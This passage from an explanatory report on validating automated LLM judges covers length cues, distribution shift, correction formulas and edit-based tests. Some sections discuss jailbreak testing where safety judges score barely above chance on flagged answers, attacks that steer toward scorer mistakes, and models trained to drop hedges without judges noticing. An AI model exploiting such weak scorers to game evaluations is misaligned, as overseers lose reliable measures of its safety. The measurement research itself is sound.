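| MT-Bench, human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 62.4% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| RewardBench 2 | 5,926 | 62.4% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 54.7% | 0.10 | 0.22 |

RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove a surface cue. According to Chen and colleagues, its designers tried to stop judges from succeeding by choosing the longer answer by requiring the better answer to be no longer than the worse one. The requirement evidently did not hold throughout, since the better answer is longer in 40.3% of pairs in the released data. But it did make the better answer shorter more often than not, so a program that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench's designers wrote every answer in three styles and compared answers across them, and its labels were the hardest to predict from pairs.

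Chen and colleagues argue that the problem appears only when a program is given both answers, as judges usually are. They mainly contrast 0.30 for single MT-Bench answers with 67.4% for pairs, but only the first figure is corrected for chance. On the same scale, 67.4% becomes a kappa of 0.35, only slightly higher. For RewardBench and RM-Bench, surface features predict the labels better from single answers than from pairs. This doesn't affect the main result, because the labels are partly predictable either way.

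These results describe the labels and don't show that any LLM judge relies on length or formatting. But a judge that matched only 67% of MT-Bench's votes would have done no better than a program that ignores the content. GPT-4 matched about 85% of the votes when Zheng and colleagues left out ties, so it must have responded to something more, although surface cues could still explain some of its choices.

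Chen and colleagues did not measure the human ceilings, so the validation power of these sets remains unknown. *Rating Roulette* reports raw agreement of 0.827 between MT-Bench raters. If that figure applies to the same votes, the validation power of MT-Bench is about 15 percentage points. More complex programs might find further cues, which would reduce its validation power.

There are also reasons to doubt that LLM judges reach their agreement with experts this way. The surface programs learned from labels in the same set, whereas an LLM judge normally works from written instructions. What the programs learned was also partly specific to each set. Only two combinations of sets allowed a program trained on one to predict labels in the other, and kappa fell to 0.16 and 0.11 in those cases. A judge would need to have picked up the right habit for each set to benefit as much as the programs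 did. A more direct test of whether a judge uses such cues is to edit the answers and see whether its verdict changes, as Chen and colleagues also did.

Labels may be correct even when surface features can predict them. In the worked example at the start of this section, the experts ignored length, yet their scores correlated with it at 0.63. Chen and colleagues expected MT-Bench's human votes to be harder to predict than the labels of the other sets, which depend on the role each answer was given when its pair was built. But they found that the votes were the easiest to predict, and they can't say why. The voters may have rewarded length for its own sake, or the better chatbots may have written longer answers.

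Some of the same researchers built the most extreme example, a set of 5,078 pairs whose labels follow directly from how each text was generated. The surface program matched 99.6% of the labels. Even perfect agreement with these labels could not show whether a judge understands the content or only notices traces left by the generating process.

### Overall verdicts that don't follow from the rubric

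Some scorers give a separate score for each criterion in their rubric as well as an overall verdict. Whether the verdict follows from the criterion scores can be checked without human labels. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) applied this check to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. The benchmark is a good test case because its rankings of models correlate strongly with human rankings.

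An LLM judge compared each answer with one from a baseline model. It first scored the comparison for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-level scale. Feuer and colleagues looked for the weighted sum of the five scores that best predicts the verdict:

*o* = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + … + *β*<sub>5</sub>*f*<sub>5</sub> + *ε*

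Here *o* is the overall verdict, the *f*s are the criterion scores, the *β*s are weights and *ε* is the remainder. If the verdict came entirely from the criteria in fixed proportions, *ε* would be zero. The table gives the share of the variation in verdicts left unexplained, even after the researchers allowed for curved relationships and combinations of criteria.

| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
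| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning first | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning first | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, the five scores are almost no help in predicting which answer the judge will prefer overall, so a developer could not use them to explain the verdict.

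The unexplained variation could be random error or, more seriously for the ranking, a consistent preference for something the rubric doesn't mention. This analysis can't separate the two. Some of the variation could also be legitimate, because the instructions told judges to consider how much each criterion should count for each question. A judge might properly give correctness more weight on a maths problem than on a request for a poem, and an equation with fixed weights would leave that adjustment unexplained.

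Changing the weights makes little difference, however, if all the criteria receive nearly the same score, as Feuer and colleagues' other main result suggests. The rank correlation between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93. The judges scored conciseness more independently, but it had little influence on their overall verdicts. The researchers conclude that the judges' scores on the separate criteria amount to nearly a single score.

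This may be a halo effect like the one in the schoolchildren's ratings of courtesy and honesty. The correlations alone don't prove it, because a stronger model's answers are likely to be more correct, more complete and better written. Testing the judge on answers that are good on one criterion and bad on another, such as a polished explanation with a wrong result, would distinguish between these two explanations. Until someone has tried that, it is risky to publish a judge's "correctness" score as a measure of correctness, even if it agrees with experts' correctness scores, because it might agree just as well with their scores for other criteria.

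Readers of Arena-Hard Auto can't see most of this, because the benchmark converts the verdicts into one rating per model, using a method similar to chess ratings. After the conversion, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues regard this as false stability, but the result would be roughly the same if much of the scatter in single verdicts were random and cancelled out in the ratings. In that case, the ranking would be more reliable than the verdicts behind it. The four judges are also much weaker than those available in late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current judges. The check is easy to run and works for any judge that scores several criteria.

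### When the human scores follow length more closely

Unlike the scorers in the earlier cases, the ones Rangel and Davalos tested did not agree closely with people. They gave 18 open-weight language models (models that anyone can download) the official rubric for the 1,000 school essays and compared the models' scores with those of the human raters. None reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70, the usual minimum for automated scoring in real tests. The best, GLM-5.2, reached 0.604, while human raters agree with one another at 0.745 on the full dataset.

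The human scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the number of words in an essay. The median correlation for the models' scores was 0.42, with a range of 0.24 to 0.51. The median model scored the shortest fifth of the essays about half a point higher than the human raters did, and the longest fifth about 0.8 points lower.

Rangel and Davalos also tested a word counter much like the one in the worked example. It converts an essay's length into a score from 1 to 6, using cut-off points learned from 100 human-scored essays. On the remaining essays, its weighted kappa averaged 0.688, higher than that of any open-weight model. The word counter had a slight advantage, because the models had no human scores to learn from. But when the researchers used the same 100 essays to adjust the average score of the three best models, its kappa was still only 0.621. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did better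 than the word counter, at 0.748, but it scored only 50 essays, and its 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

The validation power of these essay scores, as Chen and colleagues define it, is at most 0.745 − 0.688, or about 0.06. A scorer could agree with the human raters as closely as they agree with one another and still hardly improve on counting words. The word counter agreed with the raters more closely than any of the 18 models did, so a school that chose its scorer by agreement alone would choose the word counter.

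The models respond to more than length. Among essays of the same length, the median model's correlation with the human scores was 0.36, down from 0.53 overall, and the correlation was above zero for all 18 models. Scoring by word count alone would produce no correlation among these essays. Adding length to the average of the three best models raised their weighted kappa to 0.758, about as high as agreement between people.

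That improvement is hard to interpret, because adding length may just copy a habit of the human raters. A similar doubt applies to *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz, 2025). The researchers compared human and GPT scores for summaries against measurable features of the text, including readability formulas and word counts. They report that telling GPT models to use the measures that human scores follow brought the GPT scores closer to the human ones. Unless those measures are part of what makes a summary relevant or coherent, the closer agreement does not make the GPT scores more valid.

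Rangel and Davalos suggest that models that give less weight to length than human raters do may be closer to what the rubric describes. If so, some of the disagreement reflects a fault in the human scores, and a scorer could fail the agreement check because it follows the rubric better than the raters did. They find support for this across the seven essay topics, where the models agreed best with people when human scores followed length only a little more closely than the models' scores did. On "Car-free cities", the correlation with length was 0.60 for people and 0.52 for the models, and the median weighted kappa was 0.58. On "Driverless cars", the correlations were 0.77 and 0.37, and the median kappa was 0.38.

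But the lower correlation with length is limited evidence that the model discounts length, because random error also lowers it. In the worked example, the noisy reader's scores had a correlation with length of 0.49, against 0.63 for the experts', because they contained more error. If a model reproduced the human scores with added errors unrelated to length, and its correlation with those scores was 0.53, its correlation with length would be 0.53 × 0.73, or 0.39. The median model's correlation with length was close to that, at 0.42, so it could have arisen without the model discounting length at all.

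The models agreed with one another slightly more than they agreed with people, with a median weighted kappa of 0.529 compared with 0.481. If their errors were purely independent, they would have agreed with one another less than with people, so independent errors can't be the whole explanation. The models' scores must have something in common that the human scores lack. This could be a closer match to the rubric, but it could also be a shared fault. For example, the models gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, while people gave those scores to 85%, and this clustering alone would make the models' scores more alike.

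Length may also be a partly valid sign of quality. Cahill and colleagues note that the ability to write well under time pressure is naturally linked to essay length. A student who writes more in a limited time often develops the argument further, and the human raters could have been rewarding that development rather than the number of words.

New experts could help determine whether the human raters or the models were wrong by rereading the essays on which their scores differ most. On 36 of the 1,000 essays, at least two-thirds of the models were two or more points away from the human score. The models scored 24 of these lower than the human raters did, and those 24 had a median length of 674 words, about twice the median for the sample. The original raters would be mainly at fault if experts who had seen neither score found the long essays padded, and the models would be at fault if the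 experts found them well argued.

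## Does agreement hold for new models and new kinds of output?

A scorer that agrees with experts on one set of outputs may agree less on another, especially if it relies partly on length or formatting. Distribution shift is a difference between the outputs researchers checked a scorer on and the outputs they use it on. It is common in AI testing because developers want to score models that did not exist when the experts labelled the sample, and because safety testers deliberately write unusual prompts.

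*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes three reasons why a scorer's agreement with human experts may not hold in safety testing. New models write differently from the ones in the original check. Adversarial prompts, designed to get past a model's refusals, can produce garbled or odd text. Some subjects are also harder to judge than others, so a scorer that recognises explicit violence may miss subtle propaganda.

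Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether judges trained on older models' answers stay accurate on newer models' answers. They trained three language models, each by three methods, to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems. All nine judges were less accurate on answers from newer or larger models, which solved 42% to 50%.

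A stronger model's wrong answers may be harder to spot, so this drop alone doesn't show that unfamiliar answers were the cause. But judges trained on the stronger models' answers did up to 7.6 percentage points better on those answers than the original judges, so outdated training explains part of the drop. The judges were fairly small and specially trained, so the result may not fully apply to a large model following written instructions.

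*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that changes in formatting reduced automated judges' reliability more than semantic changes did, which matters because models format their output differently. Reliability also depends on the material being judged. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models that recommend items missing from a catalogue, the judge's error rate was 2.3% on the film catalogue MovieLens and 21.8% on Amazon's. A judge that does well on one benchmark may also do worse on another. In *Reliability without Validity*, judges' rankings changed by as many as 14 places out of 21 between benchmarks.

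### Choosing outputs by their score

Testers can also create a shift by using the score to pick outputs. To find out whether a model can be made to give a harmful answer, they often generate many answers to the same request and count the attempt as a success if the scorer flags any of them. If every answer is harmless and the scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of no false alarms in 100 independent tries is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The testers would therefore have about a 63% chance of wrongly reporting that the model gave a harmful answer.

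One method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 tries per request. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over that many tries, a scorer could wrongly flag only about one harmless answer in 195,000. No ordinary check can establish a rate that low. Even a scorer with no false alarms on 300 harmless answers would have shown only that it probably flags fewer than 1% of them wrongly.

The 63% figure assumes that mistakes are independent. If the scorer instead wrongly flagged 10% of the answers to a tenth of the requests and no answers to the rest, its average false-positive rate would still be 1%. After 100 tries at each request, almost all of the error-prone requests would have a false alarm, but these make up only 10% of the total.

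A scorer can agree closely with experts even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose ten of 10,000 answers are harmful, and a scorer finds nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It agrees with experts on 99% of the answers, but only nine of its 109 flags are right. Some automated attacks make this problem worse because they use a scorer's verdicts to choose what to try next, which moves them towards whatever the scorer flags, including what it flags by mistake.

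### Near-chance accuracy among flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested how well safety judges perform under these conditions. The researchers gave four open models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. They used five methods, ranging from asking directly to running automated searches over many variations. A version of the StrongREJECT judge screened the answers, and people labelled more than 6,000 of those it flagged. The researchers then compared the human labels with the verdicts of four other safety judges.

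On a subset of 2,746 answers, half of which humans had labeled harmful, the judges averaged about 57% accuracy, little better than guessing. The classifier made for HarmBench correctly judged about 45% of one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of another's. Changing the judges' thresholds would not have helped much. JailJudge's AUROC, for example, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks on one model (guessing gives 0.5).

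The paper concludes that judges in adversarial testing are on average only slightly better than a coin flip. The data don't support so broad a conclusion, because people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 100 of 1,000 answers, 22 of them correctly, and the other 900 are plain refusals. A second judge that makes the same decisions is right about 922 of the 1,000. On a balanced sample of the flagged answers, though, it labels every answer harmful and is right half the time. The near-chance figures therefore show that the four judges could hardly tell StrongREJECT's correct flags from its mistakes, but they don't measure accuracy over all outputs or cover harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed.

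The finding is still serious for anyone who reports how often attacks succeed, because those reports depend on the flagged answers. A vote among judges would not have solved the problem either, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. On answers that the other three judges all got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. If the judges made independent mistakes, its accuracy would have stayed about the same.

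Some of these shared "mistakes" may reflect different definitions of harm, which scorers in other benchmarks also disagree about. The labellers rated a model's willingness to comply on a scale from 1 to 5, and counted 3 (partial compliance with caveats) or more as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked. A judge that looks for usable content would count some of those answers as harmless. This can explain cases where people saw harm and the judges did not. It doesn't explain well the many answers that StrongREJECT flagged and people considered harmless, because people who ignore whether the content works should flag more answers.

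The printed figures also conflict. The paper gives its total as 6,642 labels in some places and 6,442 in another. The correct total is probably 6,642, the sum of the 2,370 answers labelled by the researchers and the 4,272 labelled by hired labellers. The paper then reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which is the wrong way round. The harmful share was probably 22%, because the paper also says that answers became rarer as the harm rating rose. If so, nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms.

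To correct for this, the researchers multiply an attack's success rate by the share of its flags that are right. In one comparison, the method that relies most on repeated tries went from the highest success rate to the lowest. The adjustment is rough because it ignores harmful answers the judge missed and can be too severe when one request has many flagged answers. If each of ten flags had an independent 22% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 92%. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request before declaring a success. That helps only if the flags don't all come from the same mistake, so someone still needs to read the answers.

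They also propose keeping only the 41 requests that judges handle best, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Part of that rise is guaranteed, because they chose the requests by the judges' accuracy. A test limited to harms that are easy to judge also leaves out harms that may matter more.

### Correcting a reported rate

Researchers can rearrange the earlier formula for a scorer's reported rate to estimate the true rate. If the scorer flags a share *q* of answers, then

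true rate = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are its true-positive and false-positive rates. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, it assumes that the scorer does better than random guessing, so that TPR is larger than FPR.

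Suppose a scorer has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.089, like scorer B in the earlier example. If it flags 18% of answers, the formula correctly estimates that (0.18 − 0.089) / (1 − 0.089), or 10%, are harmful. Suppose a new chatbot is no more harmful, but its style makes the scorer flag 20% of its harmless answers. The flag rate rises to 28%, and the formula with the old FPR gives 21%, more than double the true rate.

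| | Original chatbot | New chatbot, really more harmful | New chatbot, different style |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10% | 21% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 8.9% | 8.9% | 20% |
| Flag rate | 18% | 28% | 28% |
| Rate after correction with the old FPR | 10% | 21% | 21% |

The scorer flags answers from the two new chatbots at the same rate, so telling the chatbots apart requires new human labels, no matter how many answers the scorer labels.

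In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove that the formula still works when the true rate changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. They justify this condition by noting that researchers usually keep the same judge and instructions. But the same judge can have different error rates on different models' answers, as in the right-hand column. Lee and colleagues recognise that features such as length may affect a judge, and discuss a version of the method that allows for them.

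*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found large differences of this kind. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged each response right or wrong. TPR − FPR was 0.38 for Qwen's responses but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Percentage points | 95% interval |
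|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Prediction-powered method, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The formula made the comparison worse. It divides by TPR − FPR, so a small difference between them magnifies any error in the assumed rates. A reader of the third row would have confidently concluded that the better model was far behind. The prediction-powered method, explained in the next part, correctly put the better model ahead but overstated its lead.

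Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. An interval that excludes zero is evidence against using one set of rates for both models, but one that includes zero is weaker evidence that sharing is safe. In maths, where the two models were almost level and the judge's error rates looked similar, the formula still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true difference.

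Small samples also make corrections for the judge's errors unreliable. In the study of recommendations, the researchers estimated the judge's error rate on one kind of case in the film catalogue from only three labels. The correction then gave three of the four models impossible negative rates, and the researchers kept the raw rates as their main result.

Even with accurate error rates, a corrected harm rate can be less precise than one based on the experts' labels alone. Scorer A from the earlier example finds 60% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 4.4% of harmless ones. Suppose experts label a random 200 answers to measure those rates, and the scorer alone labels another 1,000. By the usual approximation, the corrected harm rate would be 10% plus or minus 7.1 percentage points, while the experts' 200 labels alone would give 10% plus or minus 4.2. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem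 with human votes from Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the formula to beat using the human labels alone. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### Combining a few human labels with many automated ones

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the human labels. It takes the scorer's rate on all the answers and adjusts it by the average gap between people and the scorer on a labelled sample:

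estimate = scorer's rate on all answers + (human rate − scorer's rate on the sample)

Suppose a scorer flags 18% of all answers as harmful. In a random sample of 200, it flags 34 (17%), while experts mark 19 (9.5%) as harmful. The experts' rate is 7.5 points lower, so the corrected estimate for all answers is 10.5%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the scorer less weight when its labels match the human ones less closely. If the scorer is nearly useless, the estimate depends almost entirely on the human sample.

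For scorer A, PPI++ would narrow the margin from 4.2 points to about 3.6, the same gain as adding 70 expert labels. For scorer B, the gain would match adding nearly 150. The benefit is limited and depends on the squared correlation between the human and automated labels, which is 0.31 for scorer A and 0.51 for B. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests, based on simulations, that a judge is worth using this way if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, and is too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The paper also sets a minimum of 15 human labels.

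By that standard, some capable judges add little. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applied the approach to about 55,000 human comparisons of chatbots, and GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences in 68% of them. If the two preferences were equally common, the squared correlation would be about 0.13. The researchers therefore trained a program to identify comparisons where the judge was likely to agree with people.

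The sample also has to be representative. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that most versions of the method assume researchers choose what to label without regard to earlier results, though newer versions relax this assumption. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could not support an estimate over all answers, because they covered none of the answers that StrongREJECT had cleared.

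Expert labels from an old chatbot can also produce wrong estimates for a new one. Scorer A's average gap from the experts was zero in the original sample, so adjusting for that gap would leave its 15.6% flag rate unchanged for a chatbot with a true rate of 20%. The correction formula would give 20%, because only the true rate has changed, but it also fails when the scorer's error rates change. Having experts label a fresh random sample from the new chatbot solves both problems. In the example with the 20% false-positive rate, experts would mark about 20 of 200 new answers as harmful and the scorer would flag about 56. Subtracting the 18-point gap would bring the estimate from 28% back to 10%.

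All these methods estimate only what the experts would have said if they had labelled everything.

### Wrong conclusions from accurate-looking labels

Researchers often use an automated scorer to test a claim, such as whether one chatbot is safer than another. Many check the scorer against people, report "substantial agreement", and then analyse its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo shows that this can produce false findings that look highly significant. For many agreement statistics on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

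This probably happens because a precise scorer makes a small bias easier to detect. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but a judge gives one of them an extra 0.1 points for its formatting. With 1,000 answers from each chatbot and a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference in scores is statistically significant (*p* = 0.03). If a noisier judge doubled the standard deviation, the same bias would not produce a significant difference (*p* = 0.26). Agreement mostly reflects how noisy the judge is, so high agreement doesn't rule out a false finding caused by bias.

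In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often automated labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 language models redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported. They call such errors "LLM hacking", by analogy with *p*-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. However, the errors also occur when researchers make reasonable choices in good faith.

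GPT-4o, the best model tested, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, it missed the difference in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, its conclusions were wrong 31% of the time, compared with about 50% for the smallest models. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where human annotators agreed closely. More accurate models reached fewer wrong conclusions, but accuracy accounted for only 8% of the variation the researchers could explain.

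These figures partly reflect the test, which counts a difference as real if *p* is below 0.05. A few changed labels can therefore reverse a borderline conclusion, and a second team of people would probably have reversed some too. Error rates approached 70% near the threshold and were much lower for large differences. Larger models did better, with diminishing returns. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't establish the error rate of a late-2026 model.

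A researcher could easily produce a false finding on purpose by trying different models and instructions. In 94% of the cases with no real difference, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a statistically significant difference. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this figure only to 70%. Baumann and colleagues therefore advise researchers to fix their model and instructions in advance and to report every combination they try. The same advice applies to a company that tries several AI judges before publishing a comparison of chatbots.

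Human labels gave the best protection against false findings. With only 100 human labels and no automated ones, false findings occurred about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and automated labels without correction. Statistical corrections brought false findings down to the intended level, but they raised the share of real differences that were missed by up to 60 percentage points. Small human samples also miss real differences, and even 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time.

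### How often does a scorer need rechecking?

A scorer needs a new check whenever its own model or instructions change, and whenever it has to score a new model or a new kind of prompt. Otherwise, how often to check it depends on how quickly the outputs change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term "judge drift" for when a fixed judge comes to agree less with people as the cases change. In their experiments on customer-service conversations, updating the judge's instructions could restore the lost agreement, but no single schedule or method worked best for both judges.

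Companies use different routines to check judges against people. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people label about 300 items every week, with extra weight on new products. The judge stayed within the range of human disagreement in every week of a large trial, so the company never had to adjust it. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes continuous review, in which a person labels sampled conversations without seeing the judge's verdict. When the two disagree, a second reviewer decides, and if agreement falls, both the judge and the human raters are investigated. When the first reviewer and the judge agree, their label stands, so this routine would miss mistakes they share.

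Checking whether a judge correctly scores a new chatbot's answers requires fresh human labels for those answers. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled items and having the judge rescore them regularly. Because the items never change, a change in their scores must come from the judge, for instance because its provider has updated it without notice. This method detected a switch between two versions of Gemini in all 60 trials, but it can't detect that a judge has begun to misread a new chatbot's answers, since those answers are not in the set.

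Frequent checks also produce false alarms, because each check is another chance for one. When Li simulated the common practice of running a standard significance test after each new result, the test raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Teams that monitor a judge continuously need a test designed for repeated checks, such as the one Li provides.

A recheck can be useful without being large. If a scorer's false-positive rate has risen from 8.9% to 20%, a sample of 100 harmless answers would typically include 20 false alarms. The 95% interval would then run from about 13% to 29%, which excludes the old rate. With 25 harmless answers and five false alarms, the interval would start at about 8.9%, and the company could not be sure the rate had changed.

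Missed harms are harder to find in a random sample. One solution is to sample flagged and cleared answers separately. Suppose a scorer flags 28% of a new chatbot's answers, and experts label 100 flagged and 100 cleared ones. If they find 36 harmful answers among the flagged ones and none among the cleared ones, the estimated harm rate is 0.28 × 36%, or about 10%. Even so, up to about 3% of all cleared answers could be harmful, which would add about two points to the rate.

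## What evidence beyond agreement shows what a scorer measures?

Fresh expert labels can keep a scorer in agreement with experts as chatbots change, but they can't show that its scores mean what the company says they mean. To show that, testing specialists build an argument in which agreement is one piece of evidence among several. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) explains how the tester states the claim and every assumption needed to get from individual answers to that claim, then looks for evidence for and against each assumption. The testing profession's *Standards* recommend this approach, according to *Comparison of Two Approaches to Interpretive Use Arguments*.

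The four steps from the fraud company's 190 matching labels to its 12% claim make up most of such an argument. Kane's method adds the company's use of the number. Suppose the 12% is accurate, and the company is choosing between this chatbot and another that helps with fraud 6% of the time. The second chatbot could still be more dangerous if its help is more competent. As Kane points out, evidence that supports an interpretation of a score therefore doesn't validate every use of it. A bad use doesn't always discredit the interpretation either. If the company suspended every user who received a flagged answer, most of those users might be security trainers who wanted sample phishing emails. That would be a reason to stop the suspensions, but the 12% could still be right.

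Kane also observes that more ambitious claims tend to be more useful but need more support. For example, a claim that the chatbot is safe to release needs evidence about real users, their requests and any harm that results.

Testing companies that score essays by computer have faced the same demands. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* lists agreement with human scores as one of five kinds of evidence. The others are how well the program suits the test's purpose, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether they are consistent across tasks and versions of the test, and how they affect test-takers, including particular groups. Most published checks of LLM judges report only agreement.

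### Editing a text to see whether the verdict changes

One way to test whether a scorer responds to a property is to change that property and as little else as possible. Anthropic did this for Bloom by altering the models being tested. Chen and colleagues, who also proposed validation power, did it by editing the text a judge scores.

Their judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin. Rewriting the sentence in a more formal style leaves the claim as it was, so a judge should keep its verdict. Changing "this basin" to "all basins" makes it an overclaim, so the verdict should change. Two numbers describe how often a judge gets this right:

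- Invariance, *S*, is the share of edits that leave the construct alone after which the judge keeps its verdict.
- Construct sensitivity, *R*, is the share of edits that alter the construct after which the judge changes its verdict.

Neither number is enough alone. A scorer that gave every text the same verdict would have a perfect *S* of 1 but an *R* of 0, and one that changed its verdict after any edit, even a new font, would have a perfect *R* of 1 but an *S* of 0. Neither scorer would measure overclaiming. Research on LLM judges has mostly measured invariance, under names such as consistency and bias, and a scorer that always gave the same verdict would pass all of those tests.

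Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of *S* and *R* is possible, so a high *S* guarantees nothing about *R*. Their proof relies on an imaginary judge that can tell which kind of edit each text has had, so it doesn't show that the two are unrelated in real judges. They also argue that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one, which goes too far. If a judge's verdict changes equally often after both kinds of edit, *R* equals 1 − *S*. The difference

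*R* − (1 − *S*)

is therefore zero for both of the broken scorers and 1 for a perfect one. This is Youden's J again, applied to edits instead of answers. It is still better to report *S* and *R* separately, because the difference doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes.

### Seven judges and 478 edits

Chen and colleagues used two groups of edits that should change the verdict. Scope edits widened a claim, for example by extending it to a larger population or turning "some" into "all". Strength edits stated the claim more firmly, by removing a hedge such as "may", deleting the conditions of the observation, or adding a word such as "substantially". The control edits changed only surface features, such as formatting or clause order.

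One language model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that the facts had stayed the same. Three people independently labelled all 478 pairs of original and edited sentences, without knowing which was which. Any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. An edit entered the test only if most of the annotators confirmed its intended effect. That left 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that did not.

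The human check proved important. In an earlier version, a language model had to confirm that each edit made the claim stronger. In one check, it rejected all 12 of the strength edits, and each response noted the change but classed it as unimportant. Keeping this rule would have limited the test of the judges to edits that a language model could already detect. The human checkers rejected 19 of the 45 edits meant to turn a single observation into a general fact, mostly because the claim had not really changed.

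Seven judges then graded the sentences. None came from the model families that wrote or checked the edits. The researchers converted the grades into verdicts with their own cut-offs and compared the judges at points where *S* was at least 0.90.

| Judge | *S* | *R* | *R* − (1 − *S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.478 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.353 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.376 |
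| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.267 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.151 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.072 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.264 |

On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the surface edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the edits that altered the claim. All seven did better than a judge that would respond equally to both kinds of edit, though Llama 4 Scout did only slightly better.

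*R* depends on how much invariance the researchers require, because a more sensitive cut-off usually also allows more unwanted changes. The judges also did not have exactly the same *S*. Gemini's *R* is lower than Nemotron's, but its verdicts changed less often after surface edits, so it ranks slightly ahead in the last column. GLM's grades allowed only two usable cut-offs, and its low *R* may partly reflect that coarse scale.

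Random variation in the grades is a less serious problem for the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its grade for the same item only 41% of the time. But this noise would also change verdicts after surface edits, and only about 8% of verdicts changed after those edits. Most of the model's response to the other edits must therefore come from the edits themselves.

The judges missed strength edits more often than scope edits. *R* averaged 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength, a difference of 0.121 with a 95% interval of 0.052 to 0.189. The difference appeared in all seven judges, although it was only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. The two groups overlap, since the judges detected deleted conditions, a strength edit, more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit. The clearest contrast is between strengthening a word such as "some", which the judges detected 44.5% of the time, and removing a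 hedge, which they detected 21.0% of the time. A developer who relied on such a judge could train a model to drop its hedges and see little change in the score.

### How far the editing test reaches

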